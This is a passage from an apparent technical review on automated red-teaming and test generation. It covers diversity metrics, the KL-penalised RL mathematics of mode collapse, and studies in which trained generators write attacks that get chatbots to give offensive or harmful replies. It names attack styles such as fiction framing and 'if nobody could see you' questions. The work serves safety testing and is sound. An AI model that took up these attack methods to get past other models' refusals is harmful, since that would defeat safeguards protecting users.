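| CIFAR-10 | AdvGAN | 83.8% | 83.8% | 0.29 | 0.72 | 25.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | SinVAD | 52.3% | 80.2% | 0.56 | 4.93 | 87.0 |
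| ImageNet | DeepHunter | 34.0% | 2.3% | 0.22 | 4.56 | 1,080 |
| ImageNet | DeepFault | 42.6% | 42.6% | 0.44 | 0.3 | 743 |
| ImageNet | AdvGAN | 32.0% | 32.0% | 0.30 | 0.1 | 60 |
| ImageNet | SinVAD | 100% | 100% | 0.94 | 0.0 | 540 |

LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, using features from another neural network, and Mzoughi and colleagues treat a low value as a sign of naturalness. The spread column is the standard deviation of the size of the changes, and is their measure of diversity. (Their text gives DeepFault's spread on digits as 0.17 and not 0.017, but it is the lowest for digits either way.)

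A high failure rate does not show that the test cases are valid. SinVAD has the highest failure rate in the table, 100% on ImageNet, but its VAE could not cope with detailed photographs, and the test cases included plain black images. The LPIPS value of 0.94 is some indication of this problem, but LPIPS would miss subtler ones, such as a few altered strokes that turn a 3 into an 8 without changing the picture much.

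On CIFAR-10, only 6% of DeepHunter's cases failed, compared with 80% of SinVAD's. But DeepHunter found a failing version of 72% of the original pictures, because it tries many versions of each, while SinVAD found one for only 52%. Testers might prefer DeepHunter when each run takes little time or computing power.

The times also need careful interpretation. AdvGAN took 15.6 seconds per digit in the test by Mzoughi and colleagues, while Xiao and colleagues reported under 0.01 seconds for a thousand. Mzoughi and colleagues divided each tool's total processing time by the number of pictures, which was only ten for this measurement. The most likely explanation is that the total includes the time spent training the generator, which Xiao and colleagues left out.

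The spread column is a poor measure of diversity because it depends only on how much each picture changed, not on how it changed. A generator that darkened one picture, blurred the next and tilted a third, all by the same amount, would have a spread of zero.

### Measures of diversity

A common measure of surface diversity for text is self-BLEU. It is based on BLEU, a score that translation researchers use to compare a machine's translation with human ones. BLEU finds what share of the translation's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences also occur in the human references, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and applies a penalty if the translation is too short. Self-BLEU scores each generated case this way, using all the other cases as references, and averages the results. The average lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means that the cases share more of their word sequences.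 Adding cases supplies more references and so tends to raise the score, which makes sets of different sizes hard to compare.

Self-BLEU treats two sentences with the same meaning and no words in common as completely different. Embedding distance goes some way towards correcting this. A language model converts each case into a vector, its embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The distance between two cases is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and the diversity of the set is the average over all pairs:

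*d* = average over pairs of (1 − cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ))

This average can be misleading when a generator serves several goals, because cases for different goals will be far apart even if the generator writes the same thing every time for each one. Tava therefore averages only within a goal, and compares the result with the same generator before training. This gives attack diversity retention (ADR):

ADR = (sum over goals of *d* after training) / (sum over goals of *d* before training)

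Suppose two goals have average distances of 0.30 and 0.10 before training, and 0.15 and 0.10 after it. ADR is 0.25/0.40 = 0.625. The first goal has lost half its variety and the second has lost none, but the first counts for more because its average distance was larger before training. Tava uses ADR to follow three generators through co-training, and counts diversity as reduced when ADR falls below 0.75. An ADR of 1 means only that training did not narrow the generator. A model that wrote ten versions of one attack before training could keep doing so afterwards and still score 1.

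ADR also falls when the cases get longer. Before training, the average distance was about 0.25 for the shortest third of Tava's pairs and 0.20 for the longest third, so a generator that learns to produce longer cases will appear to have become less diverse. Comparing only pairs of similar length raised Tava's final ratios by 0.07 to 0.09.

For image classifiers, a simpler measure is the number of different wrong classes that the failing cases reach. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) uses it to evaluate BayesWarp, a search tool that alters the parts of a picture that most affect the classifier's decision. BayesWarp reached five or six wrong classes on handwritten digits and eight or nine on CIFAR-10, where only nine are possible. Scores that close to the maximum leave almost no room to distinguish one tool from another.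 BayesWarp also aims at each wrong class in turn, so a high score is unsurprising. Its oracle counts any change from the original label as a failure, even if the altered picture now shows something else.

The wrong class that a classifier outputs is an unreliable guide to why it failed. One failure mode can produce different wrong classes. For example, low sun might make the classifier read one road sign as "Stop" and another as "No Entry". Different failure modes can also produce the same wrong class, since snow and low sun might both make it read a sign as "Stop".

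### When rewording beats variety

Surface diversity and coverage can differ greatly. Suppose the target is a language model that answers questions about dates, and two generators each produce ten questions that it gets wrong.

The target answers all of the first generator's questions incorrectly because it doesn't account for leap years. One question is about a loan, another about a school timetable, and a third about a course of medicine, and they have little wording in common. If every pair is 0.30 apart, the average distance is 0.30.

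The second generator always writes "How many days are there between ... and ...?" Four of its questions fail because of leap years, three because the dates lie in different time zones, and three because the target confuses the day with the month. With so much wording in common, say that questions with the same cause are 0.04 apart and questions with different causes 0.10 apart. Ten questions make 45 pairs. Of these, 6 + 3 + 3 = 12 share a cause and 33 don't, so the average distance is

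(12 × 0.04 + 33 × 0.10) / 45 = 0.084

By this measure, the first set is more than three times as diverse as the second, although it contains one failure mode and the second contains three. Self-BLEU would give the same ranking. Removing near-duplicates would make the ranking even worse. Tava counts two attacks as near-duplicates if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.95 (a distance below 0.05). That threshold would leave the first set unchanged and reduce the second to three questions, one for each failure mode.

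Grouping failures by their probable cause would be better, but it needs some representation of causes. Speth and colleagues group failing pictures by their latent vectors, which record things like lighting, blur and size. To test this, they damaged a classifier by mislabelling training pictures with bright backgrounds, about 10% of the total. They generated failing pictures of the "No Passing" sign and looked for clusters. The centre of one cluster of 385 cases was 0.41 from the average latent vector of bright-background pictures. For the undamaged classifier, every cluster centre was at least 1.09 away.

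So the method can recover a known fault, at least under favourable conditions. Speth and colleagues chose brightness partly because they knew the VAE encoded it. Clustering on latent vectors would be less likely to isolate a fault that depends on something the VAE does not encode.

### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage measures the share of the target network's neurons that a test set activates, since testers have no list of failure modes to check against. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where a line of code that no test has run may hide a bug. A neuron counts as covered if at least one input pushes its output, scaled from 0 to 1 within its layer, above a threshold *t*. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) show that coverage depends heavily on this threshold. Across eight networks, sets of unaltered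 inputs covered an average of 86% of the neurons with *t* at 0, but only 1.2% with *t* at 0.75.

Their main experiment tested whether higher neuron coverage is associated with better tests. They took two standard methods for finding adversarial examples and added a term that spreads activity more evenly over a layer's neurons, so they could raise coverage at will. By varying the settings, they generated 2,095 sets of 100 images. They calculated how coverage correlated with failure rate, with how natural the images looked, and with how evenly the target's outputs were spread over the possible classes. They considered a correlation of 0.7 or more strong.

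| Quality of the tests | Strong positive correlations with coverage, of 64 | Negative correlations, of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness | 1 | 44 |
| Variety of the target's outputs | 3 | 21 |

The correlations also varied with the threshold. For one digit classifier under one attack, the correlation between coverage and failure rate was −0.67 at a threshold of 0, 0.76 at 0.2 and 0.04 at 0.75. The poor result for output variety may be because pictures that the target assigns to certain classes activate more neurons to begin with, so raising coverage pushes the altered pictures towards those classes.

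The result on failure rate is open to some dispute. The average failure rate fell from 65% without the added term to 35% at its highest weight, but part of that fall may reflect the attack having two competing aims instead of one. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that they found a lack of correlation, and that neuron coverage may still have uses. But a generator trained to increase coverage would also have two competing aims, so the result is a good reason to leave coverage out of the training objective.

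Duan and colleagues' more recent experiments are consistent with this. On one digit classifier, the coverage-guided tool ADAPT found about 1,800 failures, while the three versions of BayesWarp found between 2,400 and 3,200 with the same number of alterations. However, BayesWarp is their own tool, and the two tools differ in more than their use of coverage.

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, argue that the fault lies in counting neurons one at a time. In ordinary software, a line that hasn't run has had no effect. A neuron below the threshold still contributes to the output, and the neurons in a layer work together. Yuan and colleagues therefore measure how widely the outputs of a whole layer spread as the inputs vary. For a layer of *m* neurons, they calculate the covariance of every pair, meaning the extent to which two neurons' outputs rise and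 fall together, and the variance of each neuron. Their measure, NLC, is

NLC = sum over layers of (1/*m*²) × (sum of the absolute values of all *m* × *m* variances and covariances)

It doesn't require choosing a threshold, and it grows when inputs produce new combinations of activity, even if each neuron stays within its usual range.

One test of NLC, a measure of variety, used a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The test compared 17,500 real reviews with two sets of texts made by shuffling the words of just 100 reviews, one set the same size and the other ten times larger. A sensible measure should rank the real reviews first and the smaller shuffled set last. NLC did, scoring the real reviews at 1,280, the larger shuffled set at 133 and the smaller one at 11. Of 26 versions of older measures, 23 scored the larger shuffled set above the real reviews, and only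 one got the whole order right, by a narrow margin.

This convincingly answers one objection, since NLC can distinguish real variety from many near-copies and the older measures mostly can't. Yuan and colleagues also report that searches guided by NLC found more errors and more varied ones. But NLC measures variety in the target's activity, not in its faults, and has no upper limit, so a tester can't tell from a score of 1,280 what share of the failure modes remains to be found.

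### Counting modes as if they were species

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have missed in a forest. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied their methods to fuzzing by treating each test input as an animal and each kind of program behaviour as a species. The same can be done with failures and failure modes once someone has sorted the failures into modes.

The most useful result is the Good–Turing estimate. If a generator has produced *n* failures and *s* modes have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next failure belongs to a new mode is roughly *s*/*n*.

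Suppose there are 1,000 failures and four modes have appeared only once. A failure chosen at random and treated as the last one found would have revealed a new mode only if no other failure shared its mode. That is true of four of the 1,000, so the chance is 0.4%. The number of modes that have appeared hundreds of times doesn't affect the estimate.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, call the estimate conservative because on average it is slightly too high. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 50 observations per sample, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true chance averaged 7.7%, but the estimate was at or above the true chance in only 57% of samples.

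A single estimate can therefore be well off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound on the error. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate lies within

1/*n* + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/*n*)

of the true chance. For 1,000 failures and 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), this comes to about 0.16. The guarantee that goes with an estimate of 0.4% is thus only that the true chance is below about 16.5%. Getting the margin down to one percentage point would take about 257,000 failures. The bound covers the worst case, and the usual error is much smaller.

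The estimate also depends on how finely the testers divide failures into modes. If they counted every new wording as a separate mode, all 1,000 failures might be unique and the estimate would be 100%.

More seriously, the bound assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution. A generator in training violates this assumption because each update changes what it will produce next. Feedback-driven fuzzers violate it too, but *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) still recommends the estimate for fuzzing. Böhme tested the estimate on American Fuzzy Lop, running the fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months, and found that the error shrank as the number of inputs grew. This result may not carry over to a generator rewarded only for failures, because it favours inputs that caused failures before, whereas American Fuzzy Lop favours inputs that cause new behaviour. It is safer to freeze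 the generator's weights and estimate from a fresh sample.

Even then, the estimate applies only to that generator. Suppose that one in 50 of the road-sign generator's pictures had snow over the sign before training, and one in a billion does afterwards. The classifier still fails on snow, but a fresh sample of 1,000 failures will almost certainly contain no snow. If four other modes appear once each in that sample, the estimate will be 0.4%. This may well be an accurate estimate of the chance that this generator's next failure will be new, because the generator hardly ever draws snow. The formula uses only counts of failures that the generator produced, so a mode that it no longer produces can't affect the result.

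Mode collapse therefore makes the estimate look better. If all 1,000 failures come from low sun, no mode has appeared exactly once and the estimate is zero, just as it would be if the generator had found every mode many times.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that how often a fuzzer hits a bug depends on how it makes its inputs, so that rate doesn't measure how often people will meet the bug. They instead apply the formula to user reports, which gives the chance that the next user will run into an unreported fault. User reports or failures from the untrained model could reveal the snow-covered signs that a trained generator has stopped producing.

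## Why rewarding success narrows the search

A generator can stop producing snow-covered signs even when training works as intended, because the highest-scoring generator produces a narrow range of test cases. In practice, training often narrows that range more than is needed to maximize the score.

### Reward without a penalty

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the generator produces case *x*, and *R*(*x*) the chance that *x* makes the target fail. With a pass-or-fail score, the average score is

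sum over *x* of *p*(*x*) × *R*(*x*)

which is also the failure rate. A weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it, so a generator can do no better than to repeat the case with the highest *R*. Giving any probability to a weaker case lowers the score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. Better exploration wouldn't prevent it, they point out, since a generator trained with full knowledge of every case's reward would have the same optimum.

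When several cases tie for the highest *R*, any mixture of them is optimal. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes the objective as flat across these mixtures. The objective therefore doesn't favor variety, and the mixture that training reaches depends on chance and the starting model.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

With a KL penalty of weight β and a starting model *p*₀, the objective becomes

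sum of *p*(*x*) × *R*(*x*) − β × sum of *p*(*x*) × log(*p*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*))

The second sum is the KL divergence, which is zero when the generator matches its starting model.

To find the optimum, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one case to another. At the optimum no such move can raise the objective, so an extra bit of probability must be worth the same wherever it goes. Differentiating the objective with respect to *p*(*x*) gives that worth as

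*R*(*x*) − β log(*p*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*)) − β

Setting this equal to a constant and solving for *p*(*x*) gives

*p*(*x*) = *p*₀(*x*) × exp(*R*(*x*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out this derivation in full. The optimal generator is thus the starting model with each case's probability multiplied by exp(*R*(*x*)/β) and then rescaled. Dymetman also shows that the objective falls steadily as a generator's KL divergence from this distribution grows, so there is only one optimum.

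GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, divide the formula for one case by the formula for another, which cancels *Z*:

*p*(*x*₁)/*p*(*x*₂) = *p*₀(*x*₁)/*p*₀(*x*₂) × exp((*R*(*x*₁) − *R*(*x*₂))/β)

If two cases are equally successful, the exponential equals 1 and their probabilities keep their starting ratio, whatever the value of β. If one is more successful, its advantage grows exponentially with the difference in reward. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of two cases that start out equally probable and differ in reward by 0.1. With β at 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the better case ends up more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other.

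### An example with three failure modes

Suppose a target has three failure modes, each triggered by a single test case: A, B or C. The starting model produces A with probability 0.02, B with probability 0.01 and C with probability 0.001. A and C each make the target fail 90% of the time, and B does so 80% of the time. No other case makes the target fail.

At β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(9) = 8,103 for A and C, exp(8) = 2,981 for B, and exp(0) = 1 for everything else. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 162.1 for A, 29.8 for B, 8.1 for C and 0.97 for the rest. These add up to 200.9, so A's share is 162.1/200.9, or 81%. The same calculation at β = 0.02 gives the last column.

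| Case | Chance of success | Share before training | Share at β = 0.1 | Share at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 2% | 81% | 95% |
| B | 0.8 | 1% | 15% | 0.3% |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1% | 4% | 5% |
| Everything else | 0 | 96.9% | 0.5% | almost 0 |
| Failure rate | | 2.7% | 88% | 90% |

Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.02 raises the failure rate by only two percentage points, but it almost eliminates B from the generated cases. A tester who drew 100 cases from the β = 0.02 generator would have a 73% chance of never seeing B, even though the target fails on four in five cases from that mode.

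C is as successful as A, but it remains 20 times rarer at every β because it was 20 times rarer in the starting model. C becomes more common than B only when β falls below 0.1/ln(10) = 0.043, where its higher success outweighs its tenfold lower starting probability. Adjusting β therefore changes whether B or C is more common, but A dominates in both cases.

GRPO reaches this result by comparing scores within each group. Once A fills most groups, the average score is close to 0.9, above B's average of 0.8. B then gets a negative advantage on average, so the updates make it rarer even though it usually works.

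In practice, β can be well below 0.02. Tava trained with a KL weight of 0.005, at which the formula would reduce B's share to about one in a billion. The comparison is rough because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. With pass-or-fail scores, this division makes the penalty even weaker relative to the reward.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) defends the KL penalty with a proof that it prevents mode collapse. If the starting model gives every case some probability, then so does the optimal generator, because the exponential in its formula is never zero. The proof is correct, but it allows B's probability to be as low as one in a billion, and no tester will run a billion cases to find it.

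A real failure mode contains many cases, and the formula applies to each of them. A mode's share is the sum of its cases' shares, so a mode that the starting model can express in many ways starts with an advantage. Narrowing also happens within a mode, as wordings that work slightly better displace the others. A generator can therefore lose diversity of wording without losing any failure modes, or it can lose both.

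### When every success counts the same

Much of B's loss comes from differences in success rate, so a target that always or never fails on a given case might reduce that loss. If A, B and C all succeeded every time, a small β would leave them with about 65%, 32% and 3% of the output, the same proportions as in the starting model. Dymetman calls this ideal the filtered model, because sampling from the starting model and discarding the unsuccessful cases would produce it. It preserves B, but C stays as rare among the successes as it was before.

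In this setting, Dymetman can calculate the β needed for a given failure rate. To reach 90%, β should be about 0.23 if the starting model finds failures 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it finds them half the time. Starting from 10%, the failure rate at β = 0.1 is already above 99.9%, so lowering β further can barely raise it.

A real generator may be unable to represent the filtered model, so something may be lost. Dymetman shows this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence succeeds if its first and last symbols match, which is true of 9 of the 27 sequences, and the starting model succeeds about 35% of the time. The model in training chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so its choice of the last symbol cannot depend directly on the first.

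The easiest way for such a model to succeed is to repeat one symbol. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model would have given about 49% to the six successful sequences that mix symbols. All nine successful sequences had the same reward, so the collapse came entirely from limits on what the model could represent.

This kind of model could have produced more variety, but with a lower success rate. The one closest to the filtered model, by one measure, succeeded only 39% of the time. A small β makes even a slight gain in success outweigh any loss of variety, so training moves away from such models. Language models can condition on every earlier token, so they don't share this particular limitation. Dymetman cites proofs that they can't match some filtered distributions either, but presents collapse in real models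 as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

### What happens on the way to the optimum

The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion with perfect information. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study the route. They consider a simplified generator that chooses from a fixed list of cases and learns from reward alone. Let *a*ᵢ be the amount by which case *i*'s reward exceeds the generator's current average. They show that

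rate of change of log(*p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ) = *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ*a*ⱼ

Each case's push is multiplied by its probability, because cases that the generator produces more often contribute more to each update. In the three-mode example, the average reward at the start is 0.027, so the rewards for A and C both exceed it by 0.873. A's push is 0.02 × 0.873 = 0.0175, while C's is 0.001 × 0.873 = 0.0009. A's lead over C therefore grows from the first update, although the two are equally successful, and A's push gets stronger as A becomes more common.

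Sinha and colleagues tested this on a grid with four equally good regions. GRPO ended with most of its probability on one of them, even with a bonus for spreading out its choices. They argue that a KL penalty only opposes the drift and needs careful tuning. In principle, the penalty should also eventually pull the ratio back to the penalised objective's optimum, where A is only 20 times as common as C, but a run with a weak penalty may stop long before then.

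Finite sampling is a separate cause of narrowing, because training can reward only cases that the generator has produced. Tava's generators wrote 1,536 cases in each round. In the three-mode example, a first round of that size would contain about 31 copies of A, 15 of B and one or two of C, with about a one in five chance of containing no C. Every update that makes A more common also leaves less probability for C in the next round.

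Some modes are so rare that training will almost certainly never find them. Suppose a fourth mode, D, has a starting probability of one in a million and always makes the target fail. At β = 0.005, D should by the formula end up about 24,000 times as common as A. But each of Tava's runs produced only 36,864 training cases, and in that many draws from the starting model, the chance of seeing D even once would be 3.6%. The trained generator would collapse onto A without ever producing D, even though the optimum would be a generator that had collapsed onto D.

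### Offensive replies from a chatbot, 2022

Perez and colleagues observed this narrowing in 2022, in one of the first experiments to use a language model as the generator. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, and the generator was another copy of Gopher.

Without any training, the generator produced half a million questions, and a classifier labelled 3.7% of the replies offensive. Perez and colleagues then tried three ways to get more offensive replies. They put examples of earlier questions into the generator's prompt, favouring those that had worked. They fine-tuned the generator on questions that had worked. They also applied reinforcement learning to the fine-tuned model, weighting a KL penalty by α and the reward by 1 − α. For comparison, they used questions that paid workers had written to provoke chatbots.

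| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU (higher means less varied) | Share of three-word sequences that are unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Examples in the prompt | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Fine-tuning on successes | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
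| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Paid people | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

Whenever the generated questions caused more failures, they were also less varied. Perez and colleagues describe the results as a frontier between difficulty and diversity. Moderate training balanced the two quite well, since the generator with α = 0.4 produced slightly more failures than the paid writers with only slightly less variety.

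Variety then fell sharply between α = 0.4 and α = 0.35. Exponential weighting could explain this. The ratio of penalty to reward, α/(1 − α), acts roughly as β and fell only from 0.67 to 0.43 across the three runs. But the reward was −log(1 − *c*), where *c* is the classifier's confidence that the reply is offensive, so it was 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. At α = 0.4, the formula would weight a question that reliably drew a 99% reply 32 times as heavily as one that reliably drew a 90% reply. At α = 0.3, it would weight it 215 times as heavily.

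At α = 0.3, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Most asked some version of what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The untrained generator had already succeeded with such questions, which were clustered with others about acting without rules or consequences. Reinforcement learning made the invisibility questions far more common, as the formula predicts.

The trade-off between success and measured diversity doesn't hold for every method. With a smaller generator of 7 billion parameters, Perez and colleagues raised the share of offensive replies from 4.3% to 13.4% by choosing the examples in the prompt more aggressively. Self-BLEU, which measures how similar the questions' wording is, hardly changed, from 32.5 to 33.7. But the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 4.8% to 36.1%. The generator had narrowed towards one way of provoking the target,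 even though its wording stayed about as varied as before.

### Following diversity through training, 2026

In two studies from November 2026, Tava measured diversity after every update to the generator. The first study aimed to reproduce a loss of diversity reported for AdvGRPO, a method that co-trains generator and target. The generator was Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. In each round, the generator wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful goals. A classifier decided which attacks had worked, and the generator was rewarded only for those. After every second update to the generator, Tava trained the target to refuse the successful attacks.

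Tava did this three times with different random seeds, for 24 generator updates each. The evaluation used 26 other goals and the original, untrained target, so changes in the target couldn't affect the measured success. By the end, ADR, the share of the untrained generator's diversity that remained, had fallen to between 0.61 and 0.63. The share of goals for which the first attack worked rose from almost nothing to 85%, 58% and 77% in the three runs.

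The fall was uneven. In one run, ADR jumped to 1.41 after the first update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In another, it reached 1.66 after the second. Tava doesn't identify the cause, but a generator switching from one habit to another will use both for a while. The change in the kinds of attack fits this. Requests for the content in another format fell from 65% of the untrained generator's few successes to 16% of successes in the last three rounds, while requests presented as fiction or a hypothetical rose from none to 63%. Someone who measured diversity only in the first few rounds could conclude that training increases it.

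Runs with equally low ADR can also differ in how their successes are spread across families of attacks. One generator finished with 79% of its successes in a single family. Another had an equally low ADR, although its successes were spread over four families, none with more than 32% of them. Its attacks had become more alike within each family. An automatic labeller assigned attacks to families by their similarity to seven short descriptions, so the families are a crude guide to strategy diversity, but they suggest that strategy diversity can vary considerably between runs with an ADR of 0.6.

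The three runs agree closely, but the statistical intervals understate the uncertainty because the runs share the same 26 goals and Tava chose to stop them after seeing that diversity had fallen, partly for budget reasons. All three also used the same training method, so they couldn't show whether the narrowing came from the reward, co-training or something else.

### Looking for the cause

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compared six possible causes using three new runs of 24 updates each, all from the same random seed. One run repeated the co-training, one kept the target frozen, and one co-trained with the generator's learning rate halved. Tava also reanalysed the records of the three earlier runs.

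| Possible cause | What Tava found | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The target learns to resist, so fewer kinds of attack still work | Diversity fell with a frozen target too | Affects the timing but isn't necessary |
| Some attacks work better than others regardless of training | Attacks close to earlier successes did better in every run | Present, source unknown |
| The reward makes successful attacks more common | Successful attacks were less varied than the whole set at all 72 earlier updates | Fits the records, not tested directly |
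| Each update uses at most 512 attacks | Those attacks were as varied as the full set | Ruled out |
| A few very large updates push the generator into a corner | Diversity fell even when every update was small | Ruled out as the main cause |
| Attacks get longer, and longer attacks look more alike | Adjusting for length raised final ADR by 0.05 to 0.14 | Explains part of the fall |

After 12 updates, ADR was 0.496 with the frozen target and 0.891 with the co-trained one. ADR in the co-trained run had peaked at 1.138 after seven updates, and by 24 updates it had fallen to 0.552, close to the frozen run's 0.519. A changing target may delay a generator from settling on one approach, but in this experiment the effect was temporary. Each target update was only about 12 optimiser steps, so heavier training might have had a larger effect.

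The gap at update 12 probably overstates the benefit of co-training. Each arm had a single seed, and the co-trained and frozen runs already differed by 0.16 in ADR after two updates, when their settings were still the same. The three earlier co-trained runs had ADRs of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at the same stage, so this run's 0.891 was the highest of four. The four runs average 0.76, which is still well above the frozen run's 0.496, but one frozen run is not enough to show how large the difference usually is.

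Halving the learning rate seemed to help more, with an ADR of 0.995 after 12 updates and 0.705 after 24. But that generator had learned less. At update 12, only 16% of its attacks worked, compared with 50% for the co-trained run and 61% for the frozen one. When Tava compared the runs at points where 40% to 50% of attacks worked, ADR averaged 0.75 for the slower generator, 0.93 for the ordinary co-trained one and 0.68 for the frozen one. These averages come from only a few measurements, but they give little reason to think that slower training preserves diversity at the same success rate.

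The records also contain differences in success like those the formula magnifies. For each new attack, Tava found the most similar attack on the same goal from the previous round. If that earlier attack had worked, the new one was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to work, in every run and whether or not the target had just been updated. In the three-mode example, a difference of 10 points was enough for B to fall behind A.

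The source of this advantage is unclear. The target may be more vulnerable to some attacks, the judge may be more likely to count them as successes, or the generator may have become better at writing the kinds it writes most. Tava also did not measure whether rewarding a particular attack made that attack more probable, or try a different reward. The claim that rewarding success narrows the search therefore rests on associations in the records and on the theory.

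Early successes were so few that chance must have had some influence on what the generators learned. In the first three updates of the earlier runs, between 45% and 66% of the total push towards successful attacks came from groups of 16 attacks in which only one had worked. By the last three updates that share was below 8%, but diversity was still falling. Scarce successes may have helped determine which attacks became common, but they can't explain why diversity kept falling later.

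By the end of the co-trained run, most attacks began with the same four words. The share with that opening rose from 7–16% in updates 7 to 11 to 83–88% in updates 21 to 24. A measure based on shared three-word sequences barely changed, because the rest of the wording still differed between attacks. Over the last six updates, attacks with the common opening worked 62% of the time and all others 52%. Like B, the others worked about half the time but were below the average of their groups. Between updates 17 and 21, their advantages were negative on average, so training discouraged attacks that often worked.

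## Training methods that keep the cases varied

A stronger KL penalty can keep a failure mode like B in the generator's output, but it also lowers the failure rate. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to keep the output from narrowing. They reward the generator for novelty, give it a varied list of goals, train it to produce cases in proportion to their reward, or store the best case of each kind in an archive.

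### Rewards for novelty

The image generator *NAG* already had a term for variety in 2017. It turns random noise into a faint pattern of pixel changes which, laid over almost any photograph, makes the target classifier err. Training minimises

loss = −log(1 − *q*) − λ × *d*

where *q* is the confidence that the target still has in its original label. To get *d*, the training program lays two different patterns over the same photograph and measures how far apart the target's two outputs are. Two patterns therefore count as different when the target responds to them differently, even if they look alike.

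With λ at 0.1, the patterns changed the target's label on 89% of test photographs, and 253 of the 1,000 possible labels made up 95% of its answers. Raising λ to 1 lowered the share of changed labels by about two percentage points and increased the number of labels in that 95% from 253 to 315. Raising it to 10 lowered the share by another ten points and added only 33 labels.

A text generator can instead earn a novelty reward by differing from its own past output. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, trained generators to maximise

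*R* − β × KL + λ₁ × *E* + λ₂ × *W* + λ₃ × *M*

*R* is the oracle's score, and *E* is an entropy bonus, which grows as the generator's choice of words becomes less predictable. *W* and *M* compare a case with everything the generator has written since training began. *W* is the negative of the case's self-BLEU score, so it falls when the case shares word sequences with earlier ones. *M* is the negative of the similarity between the case's embedding and the earlier embeddings. Each repetition lowers the reward for the next one, so the generator has to keep writing different cases.

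The entropy bonus does not take earlier test cases into account, so a generator can keep picking at random among the same ten cases without losing any of the bonus. When Hong and colleagues tried the bonus alone, it raised embedding distances slightly but did not increase variety of wording. Raising the KL penalty also produced less variety than the full method, as did raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random.

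One of Hong and colleagues' targets was a small GPT-2 model that continued film reviews. Against this model, the novelty rewards made the cases more varied without reducing the number of toxic continuations. Against two models that follow instructions, the rewards also increased the number of failures. Hong and colleagues suggest that these failures were harder to find, so exploration helped. This fits Yin and colleagues' later results with a reward for spread.

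They also found 196 prompts that drew responses a classifier called toxic from Llama 2 7B chat, which Meta had trained heavily to avoid toxic output. Some of these were probably false successes. In one published example, the target told a questioner that they could not become a doctor because they were a language model, and the classifier gave this response a 94% chance of being toxic. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used similar novelty rewards against the same target with a different classifier, and the generator found no failures during training.

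Later studies also found less variety in the method's output. One reason may be that Hong and colleagues measured everything the generator wrote during training, which favors a generator that keeps switching to new kinds of case, whereas a sample from the finished generator contains only the kinds it reached last.

### Success as a constraint

The reward *M* discourages repetition less as the record grows. Suppose the record holds 10,000 cases, and the generator finds an unusual one whose similarity to each of them is 0.1. If it writes that case another 100 times, the average similarity rises only to (10,000 × 0.1 + 100 × 1)/10,100 = 0.109, so the repetition barely lowers the reward.

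*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) averages over only the 16 most similar earlier cases. In the example, 16 repeats are enough to raise the average similarity from 0.1 to 1, so the reward for novelty drops sharply.

They also stopped maximising success. DiveR-CT maximises novelty on the condition that the average score for success stays above a threshold *t*. Training looks for the generator that maximises, and the weight λ ≥ 0 that minimises,

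novelty − λ × (*t* − average score)

While the average is below *t*, λ rises and success counts for more in training. Once it is above *t*, λ falls towards zero and training shifts towards novelty. A similar constraint keeps the cases from becoming gibberish.

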